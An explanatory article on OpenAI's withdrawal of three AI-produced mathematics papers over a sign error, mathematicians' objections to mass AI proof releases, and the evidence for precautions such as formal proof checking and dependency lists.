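According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the withdrawals by saying that the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. The spokesperson called this an iterative process. Correcting errors in public is much better than hiding them, but the policy leaves much of the work of finding them to people who did not ask for it. A campaign group of professional mathematicians, whose Chinese name translates as the Human Mathematics Association, made this complaint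 on 7 October. The group called the release a show of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted its statement.

OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton beforehand, and set up procedures for revisions and citations. 机器之心 judged that the first corrections followed the group's principle that changes should leave a visible trace. OpenAI named the error, listed the papers that depended on it and kept the old versions available, so anyone who had already used the K3 papers could find out exactly what had failed.

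### What the Fields medallists object to

In a declaration published on 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists objected to AI companies using mathematics as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could harm the field. Little of the declaration is about errors.

The declaration does bear on reliability, though, because it describes what usually happens to a new proof. According to Tao and the other signatories, mathematicians discuss the proof in talks, simplify it and connect it to earlier work, until ideally a student can read it in a textbook. They value this process because it produces understanding, but it also helps people find mistakes that a referee missed. The signatories write that when companies rush to announce solutions, there is no time to write up the work properly, isolate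 the new ideas or cite earlier work.

One reviewer found parts of OpenAI's August proof about the volume of convex shapes too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the proof as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error, a gap in a necessary step, and an omission that a reader can fill in. The reviewer found no errors, and without such a label, a reader might think the reviewer had confirmed that there were none.

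The October release came 25 days after the declaration. In the announcement, OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases, and funding for workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results from AI. These measures answer part of the complaint, because better exposition would make results easier to check and the funding would pay some people to do work that the release had created. They do not address the pace of publication, since the company made these promises while publishing 722 manuscripts at once. The medallists' objection would also remain even if all the manuscripts were correct.

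### Which precautions have been tested

Formal proof has had the largest trial. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues start from the premise that unreliability limits the use of language models in mathematical research, and describe their work as the first large-scale evaluation of formal proofs for solving open problems. Some of the accepted proofs in this trial, on Erdős problems, did not settle the intended question. The trial therefore supports using Lean to exclude invalid arguments, but not as a substitute for checking that the formal statement matches the question.

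Smaller experiments support a few other practices. The QED trial provides evidence for using a strict checker that cannot see the author's working, and *BrokenMath* provides evidence for asking a model to check a statement before trying to prove it. The evidence for requiring exact quotations from cited papers is weaker because it comes from only two problems.

The evidence for other precautions comes from individual cases. ProofCouncil's calculations refuted several lemmas before they got into a proof, but no one has run the system with and without these calculations to see how many more proofs would have failed. Listing what each paper depends on let OpenAI withdraw the K3 papers together with their source. Such lists limit the damage after someone finds an error, but they don't help anyone find it. There is no comparable evidence that disclosure rules reduce errors, or that asking a second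 chatbot for objections saves a mathematician time overall.

Mathematicians also gain confidence in a theorem when other people use it, but how much depends on how they use it. One of OpenAI's August results concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. It shows that the problem is hard in n dimensions even if the answer only has to be within a factor of n^(1/400) of the best distance. Sienicki and Sienicki point to a later preprint by Song that raises the factor to almost n^(1/8). If Song's theorem is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's weaker conclusion follows from it, even if OpenAI's own proof is wrong.

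Two other papers used the method from OpenAI's work on non-sofic groups to build new examples. This required studying the method closely, which is some evidence that it works. But neither paper verified OpenAI's proof line by line, and any error in the method would also affect the new examples. OpenAI's two K3 papers had also reused an earlier construction, and doing so did not reveal the wrong sign.
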